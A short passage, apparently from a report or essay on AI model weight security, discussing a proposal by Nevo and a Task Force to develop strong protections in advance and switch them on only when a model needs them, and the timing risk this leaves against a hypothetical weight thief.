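Nevo and the Task Force propose a compromise in which labs and the government develop the strongest protections now but switch them on only when a model needs them. This avoids most of the burden on research in the meantime, although someone must still pay for buildings and chips that may stand unused. It also requires a lab to recognise the need early. If the lab decides only after training the model, the weights could spend up to six months under weaker protection during the switch, whereas the thief in the invented example with 16-fold compression needed less than two weeks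 to steal them.
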